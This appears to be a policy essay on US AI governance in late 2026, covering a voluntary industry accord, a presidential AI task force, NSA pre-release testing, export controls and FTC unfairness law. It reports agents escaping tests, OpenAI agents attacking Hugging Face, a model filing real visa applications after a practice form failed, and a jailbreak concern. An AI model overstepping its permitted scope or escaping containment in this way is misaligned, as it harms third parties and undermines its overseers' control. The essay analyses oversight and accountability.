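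The auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), but the company decides what it intends. If a developer designs its monitoring to catch half of its agents' unauthorised actions, and a test shows that it catches 52%, the controls are operating as intended even though they miss nearly half of the actions. The accord also calls for "robust" controls, but it doesn't specify how much a robust system has to catch.

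The company also chooses the auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a testing method. The signatories plan to meet regularly and write their own standards.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to sign, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

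Officials and the signatories agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has to say what its controls must achieve. An auditor who helped write the standards during that month would then be auditing the company against her own advice.

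### A task force that coordinates and advises

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Trump assigned the force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It has no budget and no authority from Congress. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted the day after the announcement that nothing released by then gave the force a role in enforcing the accord.

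*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to send Trump its recommendations. The deadline is therefore about 12 February 2027. The force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

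By then the force had responded to its first incident. Anthropic had been testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, and the department processed none of them.

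In a statement on 9 October, the force told AI companies that they had to report such incidents and repair any harm. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), it presented this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

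It is unclear what made this an obligation. The accord's four layers don't include reporting incidents to the government, and a president generally needs a statute to impose duties on private companies. A week later, three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. They include notifying the government, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes all ten as voluntary. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Clayton cited the visa applications to explain why the force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests he didn't think an enforceable duty existed yet.

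At its meeting on 12 November the force offered companies incentives to report incidents, but accounts differ on which companies would benefit. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes options for letting banks, power companies and other providers of critical infrastructure disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. However, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents.

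If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, relief for the hospital protects a victim that might otherwise hide its weak security, while relief for the developer protects the company whose agent did the damage. Protecting the developer would be hard to reconcile with what Clayton had told AI companies in October: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

Up to early December 2026, the force has coordinated and advised, but it is not yet an adjudicator. It came closest when, by Clayton's account, it told Anthropic to help the organisations its models had affected and to patch their systems. "Delayed" and "inadequate" are vague standards, and the force would become an adjudicator if it started deciding whether a particular company had reported too late or done too little. To punish anyone, it would need either a new law or the help of an agency that already has the power. Ferguson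 and Michael both hold senior posts in such agencies, so a company may take a warning from them more seriously than the force's own powers would justify.

Congress could instead give the decision to a court. Under the bill Anthropic drafted, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The adjudicator would then be a judge with life tenure who applies a written standard of harm.

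### Voluntary tests and compulsory export controls

The administration already has a way to examine models before their release. At the start of June 2026, Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The order asks developers to let the government see their most powerful models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects classified networks, uses secret benchmarks to decide which models qualify, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026).

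Publishing a list of dangerous tasks could help attackers and let developers train their models to do badly on the tests, but secrecy makes the NSA's discretion much harder to check. A developer can work out whether its model is above the EU's published computing threshold, but an American developer can't do that with a classified benchmark. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials apply the benchmark equally to every company.

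The order disclaimed any intention to create a licensing system. When Anthropic then decided to widen access to Fable and Mythos, two of its most capable models, the White House invoked export controls. The controls covered foreign nationals wherever they lived, including inside the United States, where export law can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. Anthropic found the restriction too complex to enforce and shut the models down for everyone. Fable returned some weeks later, after private talks, with stricter safeguards.

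The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result a licensing system in disguise. It complains that outsiders don't know what made the models too dangerous to release or what later made them safe enough. It says officials gave their evidence verbally, without a report from expert evaluators, and the industry had no warning that officials might use export controls. It expects companies that refuse the "voluntary" tests to face retaliation.

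Cato's own account also includes a plausible reason for the government's action. Another private organisation had raised concerns about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. If it worked, foreign spies or criminals could have used abilities that Anthropic had meant to block. Export controls are aimed at foreign access, and officials can impose them much faster than Congress can pass a law. Anthropic claimed that officials had earlier tested the model and assured the company it was safe, but a jailbreak that surfaced later would be a good reason to reconsider.

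The episode is therefore better evidence of arbitrary power than of political revenge. Anthropic says it had cooperated with the tests, so the controls can't have been a punishment for refusing to take part. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't the only target, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request. To show favouritism, a critic would need to compare how officials treated two companies whose models had similar weaknesses. Only the government can make that comparison while the tests and reasons are secret.

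A lawsuit might not have revealed much either. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. If the White House relied on that law, Anthropic could have raised constitutional objections but could hardly have asked a judge whether the decision was reasonable. This is Dworkin's second sense of discretion, in which nobody else has the power to reverse the official.

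Civilian testers could provide evidence that others can examine, but their position is weak. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department, tests models and their safeguards. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It lost one director within days of hiring him in April and the next after a few months. It also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

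Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think a closer link to the president could bring it more attention and money. The centre already belonged to a department whose head the president can dismiss, so it was never fully independent. Publishing its findings was probably better protection, because outsiders would have noticed if its conclusions suddenly changed.

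### The meaning of "unfair"

The FTC's statute is much older. In 1938 Congress banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and left the agency to decide what counted as one. The president nominates its five commissioners for seven-year terms and the Senate confirms them, though since *Slaughter* he can dismiss them at will. They vote on whether to accuse a company, which can settle or contest the case and eventually appeal to a federal court. A first finding of unfairness usually leads to an order to stop, and fines follow only if the company disobeys.

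In 1978 the FTC considered banning television advertising aimed at young children, partly because sugary foods damaged their teeth. The *Washington Post* accused it of wanting to be a "national nanny". In 1980 Congress let the agency's funding lapse, which briefly closed it. Congress also barred it from using unfairness as the basis for a rule on children's advertising. That December the FTC promised senators that it would apply a narrower test of unfairness, which Congress wrote into law in 1994.

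Under that test, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC may consider public policy as evidence but may not make it the main basis for its decision.

Suppose a developer tests hacking agents in a poorly isolated system, and the agents escape and break into 2,000 small businesses, each of which spends $500 on repairs. The FTC can treat small businesses as consumers, and it counts small harms to many people as substantial. If proper isolation would have cost $200,000 and delayed nothing useful, the $1 million of damage outweighs what the developer saved. The businesses could hardly have defended themselves against a test they knew nothing about, so running it without proper isolation looks like an unfair practice.

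The test works less well for rare disasters. If a model carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, it is unclear whether releasing it is "likely" to cause injury. In 2016 the FTC ruled against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' records through file-sharing software. The FTC argued that a large enough potential harm can make a practice unfair even if the chance of it is low. A federal appeals court doubted this reading when it suspended the FTC's order. In 2018 the court threw the order out for a different reason, which was that the order told LabMD to run a "reasonable" security programme without saying what that meant. The FTC can therefore enforce a vague statute, but a court may overturn its order if the order is just as vague.

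### Rytr's fake reviews, decided twice

The narrower test still leaves commissioners room to disagree, as a case about the AI writing tool Rytr shows. One of its features generated customer reviews from a few words of instruction and added details the user had not supplied. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving its customers the means to deceive people, and of an unfair practice. It alleged that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and the final order that December banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

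The commissioners had split three to two on party lines. The Democratic majority thought the feature had little use except to produce fake reviews. The two Republicans, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, replied that the complaint identified no real injury, only the possibility that customers would misuse a general tool.

In December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to set the order aside. Of the three Democrats, Lina Khan had left and Trump had dismissed the other two. Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador, a newly appointed Republican, concluded that the complaint had failed to meet the legal test and that the order burdened AI innovation.

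The statute and the alleged facts were the same both times, so this is close to a controlled comparison of different deciders. The comparison is imperfect because in July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, had told the FTC to review its earlier orders and seek to set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Meador might have been following the president's wishes, his own views or both. Ferguson's vote is easier to explain, because he had taken the same position in 2024, while Joe Biden was president.

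The original vote is therefore clearer evidence that preferences drove the outcome, since all five commissioners considered the same file on the same day. The reversal shows that a change of members can undo a decision within a year. The dispute was partly about law, because "likely to cause substantial injury" can reasonably mean different things. But if reasonable readings divide by party, whoever appoints the majority determines which reading prevails. No court decided which side was right, because Rytr never contested the case.

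### The 2026 inquiry

Ferguson is now investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped from tests, according to Stan. At the start of October he expected the FTC to send formal demands within weeks. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that also covered other laboratories. If the demands become public, they should show which account of the inquiry's scope is more accurate.

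METR may be involved as a witness, since it studied the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The FTC's powers mostly cover for-profit businesses, but it can also demand documents from others who hold evidence.

Ferguson can pursue these companies without contradicting his position on Rytr, where he objected to blaming a toolmaker for what its customers might do. In the visa case, the model submitted the forms during the developer's own test, without any customer telling it to. He would still have to show substantial injury, which would be difficult for 20 applications that nobody processed and easier for a break-in that cost its victims money.

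The FTC could also give the accord some legal force. It has long treated breaking public promises to customers as deceptive. If a signatory advertised its independent audits but never hired an auditor, the FTC could plausibly bring a case, although it would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. The decision to bring a case would fall to Ferguson, who attended the signing of the accord and whose job depends on the president who signed it.

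His two roles may also discourage companies from being candid. A developer that tells the Super Intelligence Force about an escaped agent is also telling the head of the agency investigating such escapes. A promise of limited liability would help, but the force can't make one on the FTC's behalf, and a later commission might not honour one.

### Whom voters can remove

The Rytr reversal illustrates the case for political control. Voters elected a president who favoured lighter regulation, and 13 months later the FTC's policy on AI tools had changed. Public pressure can also work between elections. Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, but he set up the force after a summer of incidents alarmed the public.

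The November 2026 midterm elections show how slowly that control can work. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash, and cites a finding that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He favours strong regulation, so he may be interpreting the result too favourably. But even he expects little from a strong AI bill that Trump opposes, because Democrats would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

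Trump can't run again, so voters can punish only his party, and they must do it with the same vote that judges him on prices, war and immigration. Until January 2029 he can keep or replace every official who decides these questions, whatever voters think about AI.

Voters also need to know what the officials decided. The NSA's benchmarks are secret, CAISSI has stopped publishing, and Anthropic negotiated Fable's return in private. If nobody outside the government sees the test results, a president can avoid blame for allowing a dangerous model onto the market or for blocking a safe one to hurt a company he dislikes. Cato proposes a statute with clear criteria and outside checks on the officials who apply them. Congress could write one that leaves the final decision with the president's appointees but requires them to publish their reasons within a fixed time, with only the dangerous technical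 details removed.
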